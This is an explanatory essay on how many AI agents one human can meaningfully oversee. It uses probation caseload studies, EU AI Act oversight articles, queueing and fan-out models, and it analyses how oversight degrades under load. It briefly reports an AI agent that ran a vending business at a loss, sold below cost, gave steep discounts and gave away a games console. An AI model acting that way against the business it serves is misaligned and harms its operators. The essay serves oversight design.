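# How many AI agents one person can meaningfully oversee

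## The basic ideas behind caseloads and oversight of AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human input, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's payment software. A run is an agent's work on one task from start to finish. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing when a run goes wrong and stepping in, and the oversight ratio is the number of agents per overseer. With one agent and one attentive person, oversight may work well enough. At some higher ratio, the overseer still signs off on the work but no longer affects it. Where that point lies is an open question for AI agents. Probation and child welfare services have faced a version of this question for decades, because they have to decide how many cases are too many for one worker.

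A system counts as an agent partly because it works with limited human attention. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as software that autonomously plans and acts to reach a user's goals by using tools and interacting with its environment. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explicitly includes "only limited human oversight" in its definition. People use agents so that they can attend to something else, and any oversight scheme has to work against that purpose.

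### Four ways to oversee an agent

An overseer can approve single actions. The agent stops before a step such as deleting a file or sending a payment and waits for approval. Passing an action or a case to a human for a decision in this way is called an escalation. An overseer can also watch live, reading the agent's reasoning and tool use as they appear and interrupting when something looks wrong. Alternatively, an overseer can review finished work, such as a change to a program or a draft contract, before anyone relies on it. An organisation can also audit a sample of finished runs, examining those closely and leaving the rest unread.

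In practice, oversight takes in a little more than this list. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, and found at least four forms of oversight work. Two of these, real-time monitoring and post hoc review, correspond to watching live and reviewing finished work. The developers also set rules for the agent before giving it a task ("a priori control") and worked out a plan with it ("co-planning"). Both happen before the agent acts, so they reduce the number of failures but don't catch those that remain. Auditing a sample is not among the four, which is unsurprising because these developers mostly look after their own agents. Such audits matter more to an organisation whose agents finish more runs than its staff can read.

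Most organisations will mix these methods. Triage means sorting cases by risk so that reviewers spend their limited time on the riskiest first. A risk tier is a group of cases or actions that receive the same level of review. A bank might require approval for every payment above a certain sum and audit one in fifty of the smaller ones.

### What makes oversight meaningful

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. A person who clicks "approve" on everything could satisfy this definition, and Mitchell and colleagues stress that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. A stricter standard requires the overseer to look at the case, recognise the problem, and be able to act before the harm is done.

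All three have to hold at once, so the chances multiply:

share of failures caught = (share looked at) × (share recognised, of those looked at) × (share stopped in time, of those recognised)

Suppose an overseer looks at 80% of the runs that are going wrong, recognises the problem in 70% of those, and can still stop 90% of the ones recognised. Although each rate is fairly high, the overseer stops only about half of the failures, because the three rates multiply.

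Suppose the number of agents doubles but the overseer's hours stay the same. If the overseer gives each run the same care as before, the share of runs reviewed drops to 40% and the share of problems caught drops to about 25%. If the overseer instead opens the same share of runs as before but skims them, they will recognise fewer of the problems in those runs. An organisation that records only which runs its staff have opened will notice the decline in the first case but not in the second.

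The four methods of oversight make different conditions hard to meet. A person who approves actions in advance can usually prevent harm in time, but sees each action with little of its context and may stop reading the requests after many of them, a tendency known as approval fatigue. A person watching live can interrupt in time only while paying attention, and it is hard to watch more than a few agents at once. A reviewer of finished work sees the whole result, which makes problems easier to recognize, but the review may come too late if the agent has already sent the email or wiped the database. Auditors leave most runs unread by design. They mainly find out how often things go wrong, so that someone can fix the cause.

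Gardhouse and colleagues recount a small case that illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude an office vending machine to run. The agent repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and by the end of the month the business had lost money. Someone approving each sale would have needed the purchase price at hand to see anything wrong, while someone reading the month's accounts would have seen the problem quickly, but only after the money was gone. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it also gave away a games console, so its success in Anthropic's offices was poor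 evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The duties fall on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it.

*Article 14*, as it appears on the European Commission's page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must let overseers monitor the system and detect anomalies, which roughly covers looking. It must also help them interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces, both of which bear on recognition. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar, which bears on action. The article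 is less definite about timing. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is more specific on this point. In the passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, overseers should be able to decide "if, when and how to intervene" to avoid negative consequences.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months in most cases. Without these logs, nobody could audit a sample of past runs.

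Neither article sets a maximum number of systems per overseer. The only number of people either one specifies is for biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It sets a minimum number of people per decision and doesn't limit how many decisions each person can handle.

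A regulator might still be able to derive a limit. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and it seems fair to argue that an overseer with 300 systems and no time to look at them lacks the necessary support. A deployer would surely reply that Article 26 preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. Much will depend on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations of whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained, but finding out that one person has too many systems would take something closer to an empirical evaluation.

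Neither article applies yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, both take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems with the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Most high-risk systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

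Many agents will stay outside these rules even then. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, but one that maintains a shop's website probably is not. They also find the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems designed to operate largely without people.

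### Caseload, workload and rare failures

A caseload is the number of cases, people or agents that one overseer has at a time. Workload is the time they take. Two overseers with 20 agents each have the same caseload but can have very different workloads. If one overseer's agents tidy spreadsheets and each needs five minutes of checking a day, the workload is 100 minutes a day. If the other's agents change the software behind a hospital's records and each needs an hour, the workload is 20 hours a day, which is more than one person can do. Utilisation is the share of an overseer's available time that incoming work takes up, and formulas for caseload limits are based on it.

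Caseload is a worse guide to workload for agents than for people. A probation officer can count each person as one case, but an agent may complete one run in a day or several hundred. Some agents also direct other agents, which makes it unclear how many to count. A ratio of one person to 20 agents therefore means very little without the number of runs the agents complete and the amount of checking each run needs.

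The other difficulty is that failures are rare. The counts below are invented. An overseer has checked 1,000 runs, of which 20 went wrong.

| | Run went wrong | Run was sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer flagged it | 14 | 49 | 63 |
| Overseer passed it | 6 | 931 | 937 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that contain the failure, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The miss rate is the share of those failures that the overseer does not catch, here 6 of 20, or 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound runs that the overseer flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%.

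This overseer has judged 945 of the 1,000 runs correctly, or 94.5%. Someone who approved every run without reading it would have scored higher, at 98%. Overall accuracy is therefore close to useless as a measure of oversight when failures are rare.

False alarms also take up attention. Only 14 of the 63 flags, fewer than one in four, point to a real failure. If the base rate of failure fell to 2 in 1,000 and the overseer's skill stayed the same, only about one flag in 37 would be real. Better agents could therefore make the overseer's job harder, because nearly every alarm would be false.

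In ordinary work, nobody has this table. The organisation knows only that the overseer flagged 63 runs and passed 937. The six missed failures go unnoticed among the 937 until a customer complains or a system breaks. A second reviewer might find them, but a random sample of 50 runs would have more than a one-in-three chance of containing no failures. The usual remedy is the seeded error, a known fault placed among real work to measure how often reviewers catch it.

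### What probation officers and caseworkers do

A probation officer supervises people whom a court has allowed to serve a sentence in the community and, in some countries, people who have left prison early. The officer assesses how likely each person is to offend again, meets them on a schedule, arranges treatment or help with work, and checks that they keep to the court's conditions, which may include drug tests or a curfew. A breach of these conditions that is not itself a crime, such as a missed appointment, is called a technical violation. The officer can respond with a warning or ask the court for something harsher. Researchers mostly track recidivism, meaning new offending during or after supervision, and usually measure it by rearrests or new charges. An officer may spend less than an hour a month with someone, and has to learn what they do the rest of the time from police records,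 test results, employers and relatives.

A child welfare caseworker handles reports of child abuse or neglect. The caseworker visits the home, talks to the child and the parents, asks teachers and doctors what they have seen, and judges whether the child is safe there. If the family needs help, the caseworker arranges it and keeps visiting. If the danger seems serious, the agency can ask a court to place the child elsewhere, and someone must follow the child's progress in foster care. Parents may have good reason to hide what is happening. A caseworker who misjudges the danger may leave a child to be hurt or killed, or help break up a family needlessly.

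Both jobs resemble overseeing AI agents in the ways that matter for deciding how many one person can handle. One worker handles many cases and sees only part of each. Most cases end without disaster, but the few that don't can be very serious. Both services have also varied their caseloads enough, over a long enough time, for researchers to study the results.

A caseload standard for probation officers cannot be used to estimate how many agents one person can safely oversee. Officers help people change as well as watching them, so a smaller caseload might reduce offending without improving detection. An agent can leave a complete log, which no family does, but it also works much faster than any family. And 50 agents that run on one model may all share a fault, unlike 50 people on probation, who lead separate lives. The evidence on caseloads is more useful for understanding how supervision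 changes as the number grows.

### Why the ratio matters now

Employers are already deciding how many agents to assign each person, mostly without a figure to go on. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), based partly on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, proposed a business metric called the "human-agent ratio". Managers were to ask how many agents each role or task needs, and how many people it takes to guide them. The report argued that having too few agents per person wastes capacity, while having too many overwhelms people's ability to judge and decide, and brings business risk and burnout. Microsoft called the right ratio task-specific and offered no number or method for finding one. The people who would oversee the agents also had little attention to spare, since Microsoft's own data showed that meetings, emails and messages interrupted employees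 every two minutes of the working day.

Software engineering has since gone furthest in handing work to AI. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports, citing the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If an engineer in 2024 had an hour to check a day's code, an engineer with 45 times the volume and the same hour would have 80 seconds to check the same amount.

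The multiple deserves some caution because the prospectus is a document for investors and does not define a contribution. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an earlier company figure that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The two figures may well measure different things. At eight times the volume, the hour of checking shrinks to seven and a half minutes. Automated tests and other models can do part of the checking, and not every line needs a human reader. But on either figure, engineers who still read all the code must spend many more hours reading or read much faster.

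## How to calculate the number of cases one person can hold

The basic calculation divides the time an overseer has by the time each case takes:

cases = available minutes ÷ minutes needed per case

The division is easy, but both inputs are uncertain, and probation services have got them badly wrong even with decades of practice.

### The time an officer has

People can spend only part of their paid time on cases. The public probation service in England and Wales uses a program called the Workload Measurement Tool to compare each officer's cases with the hours that officer has. *Caseloads, workloads and staffing levels in probation services* (Ball, Buckley and Moore, 2021) reports that the tool set aside 20% of time for holidays, sickness and training, and 16% for travel, computer problems, meetings with a supervisor and breaks. The rest was for managing people on probation. The paper doesn't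 specify whether the 16% is a share of all paid time, which would leave 64% for managing people on probation, or of the time remaining after the 20% is deducted, which would leave 67% (0.80 × 0.84).

An American worksheet, the *Indiana Probation Case Classification and Workload Measures System*, leaves a larger share of paid time for cases. It starts from 1,957.5 paid hours a year and subtracts 217.5 for holidays, sickness and other absences, and 174 for training, staff meetings, breaks and similar items. That leaves 1,566 hours a year, or 130.5 a month, which is 80% of paid time. Part of the gap may arise because a service can count travel either as overhead or as part of the time a case takes.

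The Workload Measurement Tool reports an officer's cases as a percentage of capacity, where 100% means the cases exactly fill the available hours. When Ball and colleagues wrote, the service considered a workload excessive if it stayed above 110% for four weeks in a row. Many officers said they were always above 100%, and some had stopped checking because the number upset them. A senior official told the researchers that the tool was only meant "to balance a caseload" between colleagues, and that an officer at 130% might be able to manage.

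This defence is hard to accept, because the score compares the time an officer's work should take with the hours available to do it. If officers at 130% are coping, either the timings behind the score are too long or the officers are working unpaid hours and cutting tasks short. The service needed to know which, and its timings turned out to be too short.

### The time a case takes

Time per case depends heavily on risk. In the early 1990s, the American Probation and Parole Association declined to recommend a caseload number and advised agencies to work out how much time their own cases required and staff accordingly. *Caseload Standards for Probation and Parole* (Burrell, 2006), a later paper for the association, kept that method but added ceilings for adult cases of 20 per officer for intensive cases, 50 for moderate to high risk, and 200 for low risk. It tentatively suggested "No limit?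 1,000?" for purely administrative cases.

These ceilings are professional norms. Burrell thought consensus among experienced practitioners was the best and perhaps only feasible way to set them, and wanted each agency to follow up with its own time study. The body that publishes child welfare caseload standards also advises agencies to do this.

Each ceiling implies an allowance of hours. The last column below divides Indiana's 130.5 hours a month by the number of cases.

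| Risk level | Most cases per officer | Implied time per case per month |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 20 | 6.5 hours |
| Moderate to high | 50 | 2.6 hours |
| Low | 200 | 39 minutes |

A manager can add up a mixed caseload in hours. Ten intensive cases take about 65 hours a month, 20 of moderate to high risk take 52, and 20 of low risk take 13. Together they use all 130 hours the officer has available. If the manager swaps ten of the low-risk cases for ten intensive ones, the officer still has 50 cases but needs 189 hours, 45% more than are available. An organisation could do the same with AI agents by setting the review minutes for each risk tier.

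### An example with AI agents

If an overseer works a 480-minute day and loses the same shares of it as a probation officer in England and Wales, about 323 minutes remain (480 × 0.80 × 0.84). If each agent needs four six-minute reviews a day, or 24 minutes, the overseer can handle at most 13 agents (323 ÷ 24 = 13.4). With Indiana's deductions, the overseer would have 384 minutes and could handle at most 16.

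The 323 minutes are an average over all paid days, including holidays and sick days. On a normal working day, the overseer has closer to 400 minutes. But the agents keep running when the overseer is away, and a colleague has to review them, so the lower figure is right for a team whose members cover for each other. An overseer without cover could manage 16 agents on a normal day, but they would go unreviewed on sick days.

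The review times are invented, and the ceiling depends on them. If reviews take 7.2 minutes instead of 6, the ceiling falls to 11. If each agent needs five reviews a day instead of four, it falls to 10.

### How wrong the timings can be

Probation in England and Wales shows how large such errors can get. In 2022, HM Prison & Probation Service recognised that it needed to check how long its staff's tasks really took, and it later surveyed front-line staff. The National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025) gives the results. The agency had set a target of 10,298 full-time posts for sentence management, which means supervising a person from the start of a sentence to its end. Based on the new timings, it needed 15,658, so the target was about 5,400 posts, or 34%, below what it needed.

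The 34% shortfall is a share of the corrected figure. As a share of the old target, it is 52%, so the work needed about one and a half times the staff time the agency had allowed. In the example, an error of that size would raise the time per agent from 24 minutes to about 36.5 and lower the ceiling from 13.4 agents to 8.8, or about nine. Reading the 34% as an increase on the old target would give a ceiling of ten agents.

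Even the corrected number may be too low. The agency had shortened some of the times its staff reported, partly because it expected training to make them faster. Staff said an initial risk assessment and sentence plan took 7.2 hours on average, but the agency decided it should take six. Using the times staff reported, the agency would need 17,170 posts for sentence management, and the same correction would leave the overseer with eight agents. The agency calls both staffing figures indicative because neither went through its full staffing analysis. By either figure, the 8,300 people in post in April 2024 were about half of those needed.

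The errors varied widely by type of work. The agency had underestimated the staff needed for court work by 15% and for unpaid work by 1%. It had overestimated the staff needed for rehabilitation programmes by 12%, and had 46 posts for handling complaints when ten would have been enough. Adding a standard margin to every timing would therefore have corrected some errors and made others worse.

The Workload Measurement Tool also relied on the faulty timings. It showed fully qualified probation officers at 118% of capacity on average between January 2022 and April 2024, and the National Audit Office concludes that this significantly understated their workload. If their tasks overran by the same 52%, the true average was nearer 180%. This estimate is rough because the 52% covers all grades of staff in sentence management.

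Timings for AI agents will probably go out of date faster than these did. If a new model finishes more runs in a day or writes longer changes for someone to read, last month's average review time no longer applies.

### Waiting for a reviewer

The division also assumes that requests for review arrive at convenient moments. In practice, several may arrive at once and then none for half an hour. The reviewer can't use quiet time to review work that hasn't arrived yet, so a queue forms even when there is enough time in the day for all the reviews.

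Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for building rules and human approvals into the software that runs AI agents, estimates the delay with a standard queueing model:

mean wait = P ÷ (cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of reviewers, μ is the number of reviews each can complete per minute, and λ is the total number of requests arriving per minute. Besanson introduces λ as a rate per agent, which has to be multiplied by the number of agents sharing the queue to get the total used here. P is the chance that a new request has to wait. Utilisation, ρ, is λ ÷ (cμ).

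With one reviewer, P equals utilisation, because a request has to wait whenever the reviewer is busy. The formula then becomes:

mean wait = average review time × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

With several reviewers, P comes from the Erlang C formula, which telephone engineers devised for staffing exchanges. Writing a for λ ÷ μ:

P = B ÷ (A + B)

A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

B = a^c ÷ (c! × (1 − ρ))

The table gives the mean wait for reviews that take six minutes on average.

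| Utilisation | One reviewer | Four reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes | about 30 seconds |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 90% | 54 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 95% | 114 minutes | 27 minutes |

When a single reviewer's utilisation rises from 80% to 95%, the reviewer does less than a fifth more work, but the mean wait nearly quintuples. An organisation that wants prompt reviews therefore has to pay its reviewers for some time when they have nothing to review. In the running example, capping utilisation at 80% would lower the ceiling from 13 agents to 10, before any correction for faulty timings.

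The model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. A single reviewer's mean wait would be half as long if every review took exactly six minutes, but longer if requests came in bursts. Bursts seem likely with AI agents, since fifty of them may start work at nine o'clock or run into the same broken website. The waits in the table are long-run averages. At 95%, a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue would have shorter waits than the table suggests, because the worst backlogs take days to build up.

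The model also assumes an endless stream of requests, but a small group of agents behaves differently. Thirteen agents at 24 minutes each would use 97% of the overseer's available time, and the formula gives a mean wait of nearly three hours. But if each agent stops until it has an answer, no request can have more than 12 others ahead of it, so the mean wait can't exceed 72 minutes. The queue stays short because waiting agents do no work and so send no new requests. If they keep working and send more requests while they wait, this limit no longer applies.

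Sharing a queue helps so much because each request goes to whoever is free, but reviewers no longer know the agents whose work they are judging. Ball and colleagues report that people on probation dislike being passed between officers and call it "pass-the-parcel" case management. That objection doesn't apply to agents, but the reviewer still has to read up on an unfamiliar task. If that stretched the average review from six minutes to seven, the utilisation of four reviewers would rise from 80% to 93%, and the mean wait would rise from 4.5 minutes to about 22. That is almost as long as if each had kept a separate queue and reviews still averaged six minutes.

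An organisation can also shorten the queue by having agents ask less often. Besanson suggests giving agents a summary of the rules so that they plan around forbidden actions, and argues that halving the number of requests helps a saturated queue more than adding reviewers. That depends on how many reviewers are added. For one reviewer who is busy 95% of the time, halving the requests cuts the mean wait from 114 minutes to about five, while adding a second reviewer cuts it to under two. Reducing requests is still worth trying first, because changing the agents' instructions costs much less than paying another reviewer.

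### Refusing when a review would come too late

How long a request can safely wait depends on the action. Besanson defines a reversibility window as the time within which someone can still undo an action without mounting costs. A colleague can restore a deleted draft next week, but a bank may be unable to recall a payment after a few minutes. If the mean wait is longer than the window, the overseer will often review actions after it is too late to undo them.

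Besanson proposes that the system deny any request that no reviewer can handle within the time limit, because approving by default would turn the safeguard off when reviewers were busiest. In the worked example, an agent tries to place a purchase order for €50,000 or more. The software holds the order and sends it to a manager, who has 600 seconds to approve, change or reject it. If the manager doesn't answer in time, the order is not placed.

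Comparing the mean wait with the window is too lenient a test, however. In the one-reviewer model, the share of requests still without a decision after t minutes is:

e^(−(1 − ρ) × t ÷ average review time)

With a ten-minute window and reviews that average six minutes, the share of requests that miss the deadline is 43% at 50% utilisation, even though the mean wait is only six minutes. At 80% utilisation it is 72%. Even a reviewer with no other work would miss the deadline 19% of the time, because some reviews take longer than ten minutes. The real shares would be somewhat lower, since requests that time out leave the queue and free the reviewer for others. An organisation that adopted the rule with one moderately busy reviewer would still refuse a large share of its agents' legitimate requests.

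That drawback is also an argument for the rule, because refused orders annoy people and someone will ask why so many are failing. If the system approved unanswered requests, overload would cause no visible trouble until one of the approved actions did harm. Refusal isn't always the cautious choice, though. An agent trying to cut off an intruder's access to a network should probably not have to wait for an absent manager. For actions like this, an organisation has to decide beforehand whether acting wrongly or failing to act would be worse.

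### Fan-out

Robotics researchers approached the same problem from the machine's side. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and on interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it going again:

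fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

An AI agent that runs for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention has a fan-out of ten. Ten such agents take up all of the overseer's time in each 50-minute cycle, so the formula describes a person at 100% utilisation, who moves from one agent to the next without a pause.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct it for the time that machines spend waiting:

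fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the agent in the example waits five minutes for the overseer, fan-out drops from 10 to 5.5. If it waits ten minutes, fan-out drops to 4.

Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three kinds of waiting. A drone waits while the operator works out what to do about it, which the formula counts as interaction time. It may also queue while the operator deals with another drone, or wait because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. The queueing model leaves out this last delay because it assumes the operator knows immediately when a case needs attention. Operators miss problems when they are overloaded, and also when they have so little to do that they get bored.

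In Cummings and Mitchell's experiments, operators supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67%, and most of the delay came from operators not noticing that a drone needed attention. Even with a highly automated system, in which operators only had to step in for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. In the agent example, a 67% reduction would lower the limit from ten agents to about three, and a 36% reduction would lower it to about six. A mean wait of 3.3 minutes is enough to cause the 36% reduction.

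They also cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. If that limit held for people reviewing AI agents, the ceiling in the earlier example would fall from 13 to nine, or to six after the correction for faulty timings. The limit comes from studies of people controlling machines, and reading an agent's finished work may tire people differently. Cummings and Mitchell present even their corrected fan-out as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person can control.

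Interaction time grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Goodrich point out that the operator has to choose which robot to help next, recall or find out what it was doing, and then plan and give an instruction. They think regaining this context probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. If the five minutes of attention grow by half a minute for every agent beyond the first, fan-out falls from ten to fewer than seven, even without any waiting.

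More capable agents can run for longer on their own, but this raises fan-out only if checking time grows more slowly than run time. An agent that ran for four hours and still needed only five minutes of a person's time would have a fan-out of 49. Four hours of work usually leaves more to check than 45 minutes does, however, and if checking time grows in proportion to the length of the run, fan-out stays at ten.

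Neglect time is also difficult to measure for a machine that fails without slowing down. The simplest robot that Olsen and Goodrich describe stops at an obstacle and waits, so anyone can see when it needs help. They note that a robot can also drive quickly towards its target and into a dead end, looking effective until it gets there. An AI agent that has misunderstood its task is more like the second robot. Its neglect time ends when it goes wrong, but the overseer still sees it working.

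### What the formulas leave out

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) applies the same kind of time budget to software teams. It simulates developers working alongside AI agents and searches for the cheapest mix of the two. Each supervised agent takes a fixed number of a developer's hours, which good documentation can reduce. The simulation rejects any team in which monitoring would take all the hours left after developers talk to each other. The remaining time goes first to reviewing design proposals, then to problems that agents couldn't solve, and finally to the developers' own coding. If the queues for human decisions grow, the agents work more slowly and introduce more bugs.

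The model represents the attention that agents require in more detail than fan-out does, but it leaves out what that attention achieves. In Herbold's simulation, code-reviewing agents, security audits and automated tests each have a probability of finding a bug, while human monitoring has none, so a careful developer finds no more bugs than a careless one. This is a reasonable simplification in a study of costs, but it means that the resulting number of agents per developer can't be read as a safe number.

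The other formulas also don't show whether the overseer will recognise a problem when they see it. Dividing the available minutes only shows how many runs they can look at, and queueing theory only shows whether they can look soon enough to act.

A time study is not enough either, because it records how long people take rather than how long the job needs. Overloaded reviewers hurry, and their short average time then seems to justify the load. Both figures in the dispute over whether a risk assessment takes 7.2 hours or six have this weakness, since neither comes from checking which assessments were good. Inspectors checked quality separately and, according to the National Audit Office, found in 2024 that staff had adequately assessed the risk of harm in 28% of cases, compared with 60% in 2018–19. The inspectors changed their methods in between, so the size of the fall is uncertain, and inexperienced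 staff may explain part of it.

Because the formulas leave out quality, they also give a higher ceiling to an overseer who skims. If the overseer with 13 agents cuts each review from six minutes to three, the ceiling doubles to 26. Suppose the overseer catches 70% of failures in six minutes and 35% in three. If failures are equally common in every agent's work, the overseer would catch as many with 26 agents as with 13, but miss more than four times as many.

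## Whether smaller probation caseloads improve supervision

Probation departments have tested whether officers supervise better with smaller caseloads by giving some officers far fewer cases and comparing the outcomes. The results are mixed, partly because closer supervision affects both how people on probation behave and what officers find out about their behavior.

### The intensive supervision experiments

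By 1990, every American state had intensive supervision programmes. Officers in these programmes typically supervised 30 to 50 people each, and were supposed to see them often, test them for drugs without warning and strictly enforce the court's conditions. In early evaluations, fewer than 10% of participants were rearrested, but most programmes took property offenders with short criminal records, who might have stayed out of trouble under ordinary supervision.

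To get a fairer comparison, the US Department of Justice funded programmes at 14 sites, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, chose at random who would enter them. Nearly 2,000 people took part. *An Evaluation of Intensive Probation in California* (Petersilia and Turner, 1991) reports a year's results from three of the sites. Each cell below gives the intensive group first and the comparison group second.

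| | Contra Costa | Ventura | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per officer | 40 / 150–200 | 19 / 50 | 33 / 150–200 |
| Face-to-face contacts per month | 2.7 / 0.5 | 7.4 / 3.0 | 4.1 / under 1 |
| Arrests per person per year of street time | 1.0 / 0.7 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 1.3 / 0.8 |

Petersilia and Turner divided each person's arrests by their street time, the days they spent out of custody, and scaled the result up to a year. Without this adjustment, a programme that locked many people up would seem to have improved their behaviour, because someone who spends half the year in jail has half as long to get arrested.

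None of the differences in the last row is statistically significant. Each county contributed only about 140 to 170 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even so, in two of the three counties the arrest rate was higher with the smaller caseload.

The best evidence for small caseloads comes from Ventura. People in its intensive group were significantly less likely than those in its comparison group to be arrested during the year. In the comparison group, 45% of people had a new conviction, compared with 11% to 26% in each of the other groups across the three counties. But when Petersilia and Turner counted arrests per year of street time, the gap between Ventura's two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

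The clearest change in Contra Costa was in technical violations, which were the most serious thing on record that year for 40% of the intensive group and 26% of the comparison group. A quarter of the intensive group went to jail for a technical violation, compared with 11% of the comparison group.

*Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole* (Petersilia and Turner, 1993) covers all 14 sites. According to a summary by the Wisconsin Department of Justice, the intensive and ordinary supervision groups did not differ in arrests for new crimes, but the intensive group had more technical violations and spent time in custody more often. The programmes cost about 50% more than ordinary supervision. The two Texas sites fit this pattern. CrimeSolutions' *Texas Intensive Supervision Parole* lists significantly more technical violations under intensive supervision in Houston and no significant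 difference in reconvictions in Dallas.

Reviews of the wider literature are also discouraging. *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Reduced Probation Caseload Size* (Jalbert, Rhodes and colleagues, 2011) cites Gendreau and colleagues' meta-analysis of 47 studies, which found that people in intensive programmes reoffended more, on average, than those outside them. The evaluation also cites a later review, limited to randomised studies, that found no effect. According to *The Effects of Prison Sentences and Intermediate Sanctions on Recidivism*, the one encouraging result in the Gendreau data was that programmes that included treatment reduced reoffending by about 10%.

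Jalbert and colleagues give two main reasons for these failures. Some programmes cut caseloads without giving people any more contact or treatment. Others watched people more closely, and mostly found breaches that would not have been crimes for anyone else. The first explanation doesn't fit California, where officers with smaller caseloads saw each person at least twice as often, but the extra contact didn't measurably reduce crime.

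### Why counts of breaches mislead

More technical violations under a smaller caseload could mean that people behaved worse, or that officers caught more of what was already going on. The count alone cannot separate the two:

recorded breaches = actual breaches × share detected × share of those the officer records

Suppose 100 people on large caseloads commit 200 breaches in a year, and their officers detect and record 20% of them, or 40. Under smaller caseloads, the same people commit 150 breaches, and their officers detect and record 60%, or 90. Recorded breaches more than double, even though people commit fewer breaches and officers miss 60 instead of 160.

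Closer supervision also creates breaches, because a person with four appointments a week has more chances to miss one than a person with one a month. Officers have discretion over what to record. An officer with time to spare may deal with a missed appointment by talking to the person, without recording it, while an overloaded officer may ignore it. Recorded breaches can therefore fall because supervision has improved or because it has become much worse.

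Likewise, a team that starts reading twice as many of its AI agents' logs will probably record more incidents, so a manager who judges overseers by their incident counts will penalise the ones who check most thoroughly.

Petersilia and Turner tried to test whether closer watching had inflated their figures. Within each group, they checked whether people with more contacts also had more recorded violations or arrests. They found no such link and concluded that closer watching had not raised the intensive group's figures.

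This test is weaker than it looks because many of the violations were missed appointments, each of which adds a violation and removes a contact. People jailed early in the year also had less time to build up contacts. Both effects would hide a real link between closer supervision and detecting more violations. Petersilia and Turner suggest that arrest rates in Ventura's intensive group were high because the programme was so intensive and worked closely with the police, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

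For this reason, researchers often prefer to measure arrests rather than technical violations, since the police make arrests and the probation officer usually doesn't. But arrests also undercount crime. Petersilia and Turner cite estimates that fewer than one crime in ten leads to an arrest, ranging from about 1% for drug dealing to 70% for murder. The choice of record can also reverse a result. Bouchard pooled 27 studies of young people under intensive supervision or in programmes for those returning from custody, and found that supervision had a favourable effect on alleged offences but an unfavourable one on convictions.

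A comparison would be fairer if both groups were checked equally often. A department could give each group the same number of random drug tests and compare the share that came back positive, leaving out any tests officers ordered for other reasons. An organisation using AI agents can measure detection directly by planting errors in the agents' work and counting the share that the overseer catches.

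It is also unclear how well breaches predict anything worse. In Contra Costa, 24% of people with a drug-related violation were arrested during the year, compared with 30% of those without one, and Petersilia and Turner found no significant link between the two in any of the three counties. A failed drug test could be a sign of trouble, but it could also send someone to jail, where they could not commit a burglary, so the two effects may have cancelled out. Either way, an overseer who catches many small breaches has not necessarily become better at preventing serious harm.

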